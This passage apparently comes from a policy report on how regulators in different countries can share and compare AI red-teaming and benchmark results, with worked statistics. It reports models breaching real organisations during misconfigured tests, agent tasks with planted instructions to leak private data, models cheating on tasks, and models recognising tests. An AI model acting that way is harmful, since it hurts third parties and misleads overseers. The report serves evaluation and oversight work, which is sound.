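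A cheap remedy is to have two people grade each answer separately, let a third settle the disagreements, and publish how often the first two agreed. Suppose they both call 40 of 100 answers harmful, both call 35 harmless and disagree on 25. They agree 75% of the time, which sounds respectable. But one grader called 55 answers harmful and the other 50, so they would have agreed on about half by luck alone (0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the luck:

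κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A receiving regulator who sees 0.5 should read some of the disputed answers before trusting the total.

The model is inconsistent as well, since the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a leak on the next. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises testers to define success clearly and set the number of repetitions to match. If a British team finds an attack that works 5% of the time, a Canadian team that repeats it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.95¹⁰) and might wrongly conclude that the British team made a mistake. The Canadian team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The first team should therefore repeat any successful attack and report how often it works, so that the second team knows how many attempts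 to make.

### Stopping, logging and retesting

Testers should decide in advance when to stop, for example after 300 attempts or 200 hours. A team that stops at its first success, on the twelfth attempt, cannot fairly report a success rate of 8%, because it chose to stop when the rate was highest. If the team wants to stop early, it should report the number of attempts it made and leave out the rate.

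The log needs to include failed attacks as well as successful ones. Otherwise, a second team cannot recalculate the success rate or tell which ideas the first team never tried. Each entry should give the time, the tester, the full exchange, the model version, the settings, the active safeguards and the grade. Because the complete log may contain working attacks, the agencies also have to agree on who may read it.

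The last two of the 15 steps in the Japanese procedure are making improvements and following them up. If the developer blocks only the exact wording of a successful attack, the attack will fail on retest, but the weakness may still be there. IMDA recommends also running variants of the attack and checking that the new filter has not caused new failures. A few new testers would also help, since the original team already knows which weakness the developer has been working on.

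### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose a British team makes 300 attempts to get Alder 2 to help with a break-in, and every one fails. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

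The team can therefore report an upper bound of about 1%. A handy approximation is three divided by the number of attempts.

Even at face value, this is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were 1%, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, which a program could make in an afternoon.

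Red-teaming attempts are rarely independent. If ten testers each try 30 versions of a single idea, they make 300 attempts but may learn little more than they would from ten. With ten independent attempts and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 26%.

A more basic problem is that attackers do not choose at random. If 20 of 10,000 possible approaches to Alder 2 work every time, a tester who picks one at random has a 0.2% chance of success, and 300 random picks will miss all 20 with a probability of 55%. The British team's bound of 1% would be correct. But an attacker reads the refusals, adjusts the next attempt and looks up what has worked for other people. Once they find one of the 20, their success rate is 100%. The bound depends as much on how the testers chose attacks as on Alder 2, so a regulator should never restate it as "attackers have less than a 1% chance".

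A record of effort is closer to what the regulator wants to know. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early account of the second challenge, describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to extract data from an application in English. In Khmer, the first simple question worked. Effort also depends on the tester's skill, but it shows which route an attacker would choose. For Alder 2, "four specialists spent 160 hours and found no way in" would be more informative than the percentage, and the British team could easily publish both.

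### Keeping the test away from real systems

A red-teaming exercise can itself cause harm, especially when the model can use tools. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The July breach of Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents, was a separate incident.

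Across borders, such an accident raises awkward questions of permission. A developer can allow a British team to attack its model, but it cannot allow the model to enter a Canadian hospital's network. Nor would the hospital know whom to call. Regulators who want to rely on each other's tests could agree on terms like these:

- Testers block outside connections by default, with controls that the model cannot change.
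- Someone who did not build the test environment checks the block before the first run and after every change.
- The exercise uses invented organisations, accounts and passwords, and addresses that belong to nobody.
- A named person monitors the runs and can stop them without asking the developer.
- If a model reaches a real system, the testers stop every run in that environment and preserve the logs.
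- Within 24 hours of discovering it, they inform the affected organisation and the originating regulator.
- The originating regulator informs the receiving regulators and the authorities in the affected country, even if that country has not joined the arrangement.

The protocol also needs a date by which the testers must review the logs. Otherwise, a breach in April could go unreported until July and still meet the 24-hour limit if nobody read the logs before then.

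In the Japanese procedure, teams prepare the test environment and confirm whom to alert before they plan any attacks. IMDA used simulated applications in 2026 and banned attacks that flood a system to shut it down. Both restrictions make the tests somewhat less realistic. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between a system in live use, a staging environment that closely resembles it and the environment in which developers build it. Testers get the most realistic results from the live system, but they can also do the most damage there. A good staging environment is probably better for testing dangerous capabilities, provided the report lists how it differs from the live system.

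Receiving regulators also need to know about a breach to interpret the model's score. A model that reached the internet may have found help there that the testers did not intend to provide, and its score would then not measure what they planned to measure.

### Strong evidence of failure, weak evidence of safety

Critics complain that red-teaming reassures people without proving anything. If a company announces that outside experts attacked its model for weeks, most readers will conclude that the model is safe. The Japan AI Safety Institute concedes in its own guide that real attackers may still succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails.

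Defenders reply that the evidence is lopsided. One success that others can repeat proves that the system can fail, whatever the testers' skill, while a clean result is worth only as much as the team behind it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder 2 has a serious weakness. A strong team would find such a weakness 60% of the time. If it finds nothing, the regulator should lower the estimate to 29%:

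(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

If a weak team would find the weakness only 10% of the time, its clean report lowers the estimated probability that the weakness exists only from 50% to 47%. The press release could still be identical to one announcing a stronger team's clean report.

The defenders are right about the evidence here, though companies do use it in the way the critics describe. In practice, nobody knows whether a given team's detection rate is nearer 60% or 10%. One way to estimate it is to have the developer plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of the system and count how many the team finds. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, so the count will probably overstate the team's detection rate. Still, if a team finds only two of the ten, a foreign regulator should give little weight to its failure to find real ones. If the same team does find a real weakness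 that others can reproduce, the regulator should act on it anyway.

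## Running one evaluation in several countries and comparing the results

Automated evaluations ought to be easier to repeat than red-teaming, because evaluators choose the questions in advance and software grades the answers. A receiving regulator would expect two competent institutes to get the same score when they run the same test on the same model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Network had published three joint exercises by November 2026 and works out what each member did in them.

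| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed: A and B for leaks and fraud, E and F for hacking |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Harmful requests; hacking | Leaks of sensitive information and fraud; hacking |
| Languages | English, plus 14 languages in one test | Ten | Nine for leaks and fraud |
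| Ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia, France, South Korea |
| Other named participants | None | Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, EU, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |
| Main scores | Maths 94.8–96.4% after corrections; reading 73.3–82.7 | Acceptable answers: 85.1% and 73.7% | Safe outcomes: about 46% (A) and 23% (B) |

### Three institutes and a maths test

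For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the scores still differed by more than five percentage points, and that Singapore's was the lowest at 89.9%.

The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the code that extracted the model's final answer and to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%, the US's 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%. A regulator who had received only Singapore's original report would probably have believed its figure of 89.9%. The teams found the fault because they could compare their results and see each other's logs.

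The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The score is F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
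| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 |

This time the results differed because the American team had put more effort into getting the model to perform well, not because anyone had made a mistake. Only the US ran the multilingual test, where the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Ten languages and many graders

The language exercise measured how often models responded acceptably to prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and to attempts to override their instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and other institutes graded the answers in the languages they knew (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though the scores were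 within about 10 to 15 points of the English ones.

The institutes also checked the grading of a "judge", a language model that scores another model's answers. Its verdicts differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. In Japan's figures for one set of 400 answers from a single model, the human graders marked 81 as unacceptable and the judge marked 41, giving acceptability rates of about 80% and 90%. The human graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, and might have disagreed with them more often otherwise.

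Human graders also disagreed. The French and English versions of one answer had similar content, but only the French grader thought it detailed enough to help someone disable copyright protection. A Canadian team noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a request to break the law in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

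Translation can change the test. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds more innocent. In another prompt, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word. A lower score in Malay could therefore reflect weaker safeguards or a change in the prompt.

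Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups. The reruns could have shown whether institutes agree, but the main findings do not compare the two countries' scores with Singapore's.

The UK led a separate hacking test of Mistral Large, with ten attempts at each task. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 attempts on one benchmark and 130,000 on another, but gives no scores. The network's members had agreed on prompts and on the UK's Inspect software before they began, so they had much less work to do reconciling results afterwards.

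### Agents, temperature and broken tasks

An agent is a model that can use tools and take a series of actions, which gives institutes many more settings to disagree about. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest of the exercises. The exercise's main aim was to improve test methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

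Singapore led the tests on leaks and fraud, which used simulated tools and 156 tasks per language. Some tasks asked the agent to do harm, while others were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as a file containing instructions to send private data to a stranger. Depending on the language, Model A passed 33% to 57% of tasks and Model B passed 14% to 35%.

A refusal counted as a pass if the request was harmful but as a failure if it was innocent, so Seah and colleagues recommend scoring the two kinds of task separately. An agent could also appear cautious when it had tried a harmful task and failed. The Canadian team found that agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but could not use the tools well enough to finish them. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

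Judging was harder too. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreements were usually most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

For the hacking tests, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran Models E and F on two benchmarks, Cybench and the easier Intercode. They began with common settings, then changed one at a time:

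- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random the model's choice of words is. As the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. A probable reason is that Model F had two other settings, top_p and top_k, that excluded unlikely words, while Model E had no such restriction. Two institutes can therefore set the same temperature and still run different tests. (The report's closing list of findings has the two models the wrong way round.)
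- **Token limit.** Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. More capable models might make better use of the extra room.
- **Tools and prompts.** Removing one tool or rewording the prompt had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. The models often found a way round a missing tool, but used far more tokens.
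- **Number of attempts.** Going from one attempt to five made the scores more certain, but going from five to ten added little.

The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failures on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. The test did not cause all of these failures, because the agents could often have solved the task another way. But an institute that repaired its copy of the test would probably get higher scores than one that did not.

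### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while other members often worked on the output. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, and Canada's absence suggests that money alone does not explain who ran them. The records do not show whether either country chose this role.

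Dividing the work this way was efficient, but it limits what a receiving regulator can learn from the exercises. Nine institutes can agree on how to grade answers that one of them generated, but if that institute's software cut the answers short, all nine share the error. Only the pilot published different institutes' scores for the same model on the same test. Its results suggest that competent institutes can agree to within about two points on simple maths after sharing their code. Nobody has published a comparable figure for agents.

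### The Network's guidance, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of this experience into guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft on automated benchmark tests, and refers readers to that draft for more detail at almost every step. It takes three principles of test design from NIST: comparability, external validity and control of costs. It adds more specific advice, especially on capability elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation.

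1. **Objective.** The evaluator writes down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure. "Skill at hacking" is too vague, but "ability to find known flaws in web applications" might do.
2. **Choice of test.** The evaluator surveys existing benchmarks, inspects the questions by hand where possible, and checks that they are neither too easy nor too hard. Models may already have seen public questions in training, so private ones are safer.
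3. **Protocol.** This is the full procedure, including the questions, prompts, settings and scoring.
4. **Elicitation.** The evaluator records each change to the prompts and settings, the reason for it and its effect on the score.
5. **Running.** The evaluator labels each version of the code, starts with small runs, and keeps complete logs for both the model and the judge.
6. **Debugging.** The evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failures, and looks for broken tasks, unintended refusals, cheating, and signs that the model has recognised the test.

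One of the most common mistakes in elicitation is tuning the prompt on the same questions used for the final score. The prompt may then fit the quirks of those questions, and the score will be too high. The Network advises splitting the questions into three groups: two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a test with 200 questions, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score, which makes that score much less precise than one based on all 200. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a larger test can reserve a larger share for the final score.

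The Network requires institutes to use the same scoring but lets their prompts and settings differ, so institutes have to decide what they want to know. If a regulator wants to know how Llama responds to one particular prompt, both institutes must use that prompt. If it wants to know how well Llama can read, each institute should look for a prompt that suits the model.

For the second purpose, the American score of 82.7 in the pilot is probably more informative than the British score of 73.3, and averaging the two would understate what the model can do. But the regulator should first ask whether the US tuned its prompt on separate questions, because if it didn't, some of the advantage may not be real.

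The guidance does not cover red-teaming, agents or the interpretation of results. It also leaves out the design of new tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, trials of how much a model helps people, and assessments that need expert graders. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists much the same exclusions. Tests for many of the dangers that most concern regulators, such as automated hacking or help with biological weapons, fall largely into these categories. The guidance also does not specify which steps a poorly funded evaluator could skip.

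### Two cases from 2026

The choice of harness can change a score more than anything measured in the joint exercises. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models, but a regulator who wants to know what OpenAI's customers can do with Astra may learn more from the higher one.

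Different scoring rules can produce an even wider range of results. The research non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. In June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator who counts a cheating attempt as a failure will get a lower figure than one who counts it as a success. METR did not consider these figures robust. If one institute had published the lowest figure and another the highest, without stating their scoring rules, they would have seemed to disagree by a factor of about 24 about the same model.

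### When a gap could be due to chance

Even with identical settings, two institutes will rarely get exactly the same score. Suppose a British institute scores a model at 62% and a Canadian one at 54%, each using 200 independent questions from the same large pool. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.049

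The gap is therefore 8 points with a standard error of 4.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points and includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. To have an 80% probability of detecting a real gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each institute would need about 590 questions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.08² ≈ 593

A cheaper solution is for both institutes to use the same questions and compare the results one by one. Much of the noise in the first comparison comes from one institute drawing harder questions than the other. With shared questions, that source of noise disappears. The results might look like this:

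| | Canada: correct | Canada: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: correct | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| UK: wrong | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The scores are still 62% and 54%, but the institutes got different results on only 32 questions. If chance alone were responsible, these should split roughly evenly, and instead they split 24 to 8. The standard error of the paired difference is:

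√(24 + 8 − (24 − 8)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.028

The 95% interval is now about 3 to 13 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With this pattern of answers, the institutes would need about 190 shared questions for an 80% probability of detecting the gap, compared with 590 each if they used separate questions. Pairing helps less when the institutes' results on individual questions are only weakly correlated. It also lets the institutes start looking for the cause of the gap in the transcripts of the 32 questions on which they differ.

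Repeating the same questions mainly averages out the model's inconsistency, so it is not a substitute for asking more questions. If an institute happens to choose 200 hard questions, its score will be low even if it runs each one ten times and collects 2,000 answers. The institutes must also agree on how to combine the attempts. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, its average score on that task is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

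In the pilot, the British and American reading scores differed by 9.4 points. The reported margins of error suggest a standard error of about 0.5 points for that gap, so it is far too large to be due to chance. The remaining gap on maths was 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.8, which makes it borderline statistically significant. Both teams had used the same maths problems, so they could have settled whether that gap was real with a paired comparison.

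The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that could be due to chance as proof of agreement. By that standard, two institutes with 20 questions each would almost always "agree". Before the test, they should decide how large a difference they can tolerate, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. To show that two scores near 58% agree to within 5 percentage points, each institute would need about 1,700 independent questions, assuming there is no real difference and they want an 80% chance of success.

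### A checklist before comparing scores

Both institutes should agree on the points below before either runs the full test. They can then each run a few questions and compare transcripts. Comparing transcripts this way would probably have exposed the pilot's answer-reading fault in a day. In the list, "fix" means both institutes use the same setting, and "record" means they may use different settings but must write down what they used.

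| Setting | Fix or record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and translations | Fix | A "forged" signature becomes a "copied" one |
| Model version, host and any compression | Fix if possible; always record | Two hosts may run the same model with different capabilities |
| Prompts and worked examples | Fix to compare like with like; record when seeking the model's best | Reading scores differed by 9.4 points |
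| Questions used for tuning | Record, and keep them out of the final score | Tuning inflates the result |
| Temperature, top_p, top_k and reasoning effort | Fix or record, as with prompts | The same temperature affected two models differently |
| Harness and tools | Fix or record, as with prompts | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Limits on tokens, messages and time | Fix; record how often the model reached them | Short limits cut off good answers |
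| Safeguards on or off | Fix | One institute tests the model, the other its filters |
| Answer-reading code, scoring rules and judge | Fix; check against people in each language | A judge accepted 90% of answers and people 80% |
| Number of attempts and how to combine them | Fix | The same task scores 30% or 97% |
| Cheating and broken tasks | Fix the rule in advance; record each case | A time horizon is 11 hours or more than 270 |
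| Number of questions and tolerated difference | Fix in advance | Chance looks like disagreement, or a small sample like agreement |

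## Reporting results and sharing sensitive findings

A regulator who took no part in a test can judge it only from the report. Evaluators therefore have to include enough detail for a foreign reader to find a fault like the one behind Singapore's first maths score in the Network's pilot, without publishing working attacks or the answers to future tests.

### What a foreign reader needs

In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), published by Canada's industry department, ISED, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible, in proportion to the risk of the system under test. Readers need detail to interpret a result, use it in a decision, judge its quality and repeat the test. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts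 of interest.

A receiving regulator also needs to know what access the testers had, how hard they worked to get the model to perform well, and where they departed from their plan. A British report on the hypothetical Alder 2 might look like this, with invented results:

| Field | The British team's entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often can Alder 2, working alone, break into web applications with known flaws? | Reading it as a test of how much Alder 2 helps a novice |
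| Version | The version released on 3 March 2027, with its identifier; tested 8–26 March | Applying the score to a retrained model |
| Access | Developer's servers, filters off, no account suspensions | Assuming that ordinary customers could do the same |
| Method | 60 private tasks, one attempt each; a program checks whether the break-in worked | Comparing the score with one from ten attempts |
| Elicitation | Two people for two weeks; 14 prompts tried on 140 other tasks, where the score rose from 19% to 38% | Mistaking a weak effort for a weak model |
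| Result | 21 of 60 tasks: 35%, with a 95% interval of 24–48% | Treating 40% in another country as a contradiction |
| Changes to the plan | Two of 62 planned tasks dropped because their servers never started | Suspecting that the team dropped awkward results |
| Conflicts of interest | No payment from the developer; one tester worked there until 2025 | Overlooking a reason to want a second test |
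| Not shown | Unknown flaws, networks with human defenders, the effect of better tools | Reading 35% as the success rate of real attacks |

France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle first which decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision, according to the AI Security Institute. The Canadian paper adds that a single attempt may represent how an ordinary user behaves, while someone who wants to misuse a model may ask for the same thing in hundreds of ways. The British team made one attempt per task, so its 35% figure probably understates what a patient attacker could achieve.

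A reader can judge changes to the plan only if the team wrote it down first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which researchers document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working on the model. The British team could send its plan to the Canadian regulator at that point with almost no extra work.

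ISED wants almost every evaluation to report a confidence interval, such as 74–89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Two models can differ in accuracy even when their intervals overlap. Scores of 80 and 91 out of 100 have overlapping intervals (about 71–87% and 84–95%), yet a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the models were equally accurate. Evaluators who compare two models should therefore report the difference between their scores and a confidence interval for that difference.

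If the transcripts contain remarks by the model about being tested, the Network wants evaluators to report this and discuss how it might affect the result. The model may have recognised the test even if the transcripts contain no such remarks.

### How much of the report to standardise

At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the Network's members agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation behind it. According to the AI Security Institute, they also agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat the work, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. NIST called this consensus "preliminary".

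Separate reporting matters because averages hide important differences between models. A model that solves 90% of easy hacking tasks and 10% of hard ones has the same average as one that solves half of each, but a regulator would worry much more about the second.

The members agreed that report templates help but disagreed on how flexible they should be. The Canadian institute favours flexibility because a rigid template may encourage developers to game it or discourage new methods. DSSG's *AI Assurance Report* template leaves a lot of room for judgement. Reviewers name the system, the date, the people they interviewed and the material they read, then give an opinion on how the organisation built the system and whether its results meet its goals. An opinion is a sensible way to report on a company's processes, but a second team cannot recalculate it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*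 (2026) describes trials of the wider framework on two real systems, one of which tags business documents.

A reasonable compromise would be to require the nine headings in the Alder 2 report but let the contents vary with the kind of test. Under "method", a red team would give its hours and attack budget, while a team running an automated test would give the number of questions and the scoring rule. Evaluators who left a heading blank would have to say why. This would leave room for new methods and make omissions easy to spot.

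### What evaluators should keep back

The Canadian institute makes three exceptions to openness. One covers test questions that are dangerous in themselves, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. Evaluators can instead publish how they wrote and checked the questions, general information about them, and perhaps some harmless invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could sometimes see the originals.

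Another exception is for successful attacks, because a full public account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. The institute would send the details securely to the developer and to bodies such as the Network's government institutes, and give the public only a general description.

Evaluators should also withhold some questions to prevent contamination, which happens when test material enters a later model's training data. Some mark published questions with a "canary string", an unusual piece of text that helps people detect the material later. But the string does not keep the questions out of training data, so the institute wants evaluators to leave some unpublished and compare scores on the two sets.

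Suppose a British institute randomly divides a 200-question test in two and publishes one half. A later model can solve 40% of such questions unaided but has memorised the answers to 60% of the published half. On average it will score 76% on the published half (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 40% on the other, a gap that is easy to detect. If it has memorised only 10%, the average scores will be 46% and 40%, and chance could easily explain a gap of six points. To have an 80% probability of detecting that gap, the institute would need over 1,000 questions in each half.

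The comparison can also fail if a developer uses the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. Scores may then rise on both the published and withheld halves without the model improving as much on other tasks. The Canadian paper concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially, but it does not give an exact figure.

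### A summary, an annex and a sealed test

ISED distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, what they tell trusted bodies such as governments, and what they tell the developer. Regulators who want to rely on each other's results could build on this distinction with three tiers of evidence.

| Tier | Contents | Who can check what | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The nine fields, findings in plain language, a general description of any attacks | Anyone can check the arithmetic, compare the findings with the developer's system card and see what the team did not test | Enough detail to reconstruct an attack |
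| Confidential annex | Code, settings, successful attacks and a sample of transcripts | Named regulators can regrade answers and look for broken tasks | A leak, which would give attackers working methods until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Sealed test set | Questions and answers that only the originating institute holds | A receiving regulator can request a new run, on the same version or a later one | Questions that reach the developer or its training data |

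The annex contains only a sample of transcripts because transcripts include the questions, and the test would no longer be sealed if the British team sent Canada all 60. The Canadian regulator could instead pick 20 tasks at random, and the British team would retire those tasks from future tests. If six of the 60 tasks were broken, a random sample of 20 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Canada should choose the sample, since a team that chose its own could leave out embarrassing transcripts.

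A test is hard to keep sealed when the model runs on the developer's servers, because every question passes through them. The developer could promise not to store the questions, but the institute may be unable to verify that. The institute could instead run the model on hardware it controls, if the developer agrees, or retire each question after one run. The second option is safer but takes more work, because someone has to write new questions of equal difficulty.

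The receiving regulator also has to trust the originating institute to run the same test again. The institute can make this easier to check by publishing a hash of the sealed file of questions with its first report. A visiting Canadian official could later confirm that the file still matches the hash and watch the new run, without taking a copy of the questions.

### The Paris Call

The most prominent promise to publish results in a common format came on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video. The text they produced is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published as the Paris Declaration. It contains three commitments:

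- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build ways to shut models down. Governments recognise that laws need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
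- **Information.** The signatories will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

Under the evaluation commitment, signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. The Call does not specify a host, a template or who decides which findings are sensitive. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. As of mid-November 2026, the repository does not appear to exist.

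Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), dated 10 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the same totals. The Dutch government's list of the same date adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. Leaders of all three added countries took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so those countries may have signed later. The Call remains open to new signatories.

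Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Even the longer Dutch list includes only four of the Network's ten members: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. A repository limited to the signatories' findings would therefore lack those of the US testing centre and two of the largest developers.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call cannot be enforced, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The group had already argued for such limits in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, which proposed an international body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. The body would set common red lines and verify that countries and companies respect them, because CeSIA expects people to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

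CeSIA is right that nothing in the Call would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The lack of shared limits is less of a problem for the repository, since a regulator can apply its own threshold to someone else's measurement. Signatories can apparently decide for themselves what is sensitive, which is a bigger weakness. A company could publish its reassuring results and withhold a worrying one, and readers would not know that it existed. The repository would be far more useful if signatories had to list every evaluation they completed, including those whose results they keep confidential.

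### Whether developers will still grant access

Wider sharing might make developers less willing to let evaluators in. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add independence and expertise, but it supports them only "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure. Developers have good reason to worry about security. If each regulator that holds a copy of the annex has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among eight regulators is about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸), assuming independent risks. A developer may also fear that a finding it helped evaluators in London to make will be used in an enforcement case in Brussels or California.

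But a regulator that sees only the summary cannot tell a careful test from a careless one, so it would have little basis for accepting a reassuring foreign result in place of its own test.

The developers' concerns justify limiting who sees the annex and how, but not making it less detailed. Foreign officials could read it in a secure room at the institute that produced it, which avoids extra copies. The access agreement could name the recipients before testing begins, so the developer knows where the findings will go. If the developer refuses to let a regulator see the evidence, the public summary should say so.

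A developer that can leave a market may refuse to let regulators share detailed findings about its model. Regulators have more leverage where the law lets them demand evidence, because a developer that blocks sharing may then have to give access to several evaluation teams instead of one. A country with neither that legal power nor a large market has little leverage and may have to accept a summary of the findings.

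## Registering how a model can be shut down

A regulator may learn from a foreign test report that a model already in use is dangerous. The regulator then needs to know who can stop the model, how long that takes and what else will stop working. The answers depend on the developer's shutdown mechanism, the technical and organisational means of stopping a model's training, internal use or deployment. If developers entered these details in a shared register beforehand, officials would not have to look for them during an emergency.

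### What a developer can and cannot stop

People use "shutdown" for four different actions, and something may keep running after each of them.

| Action | What the developer does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
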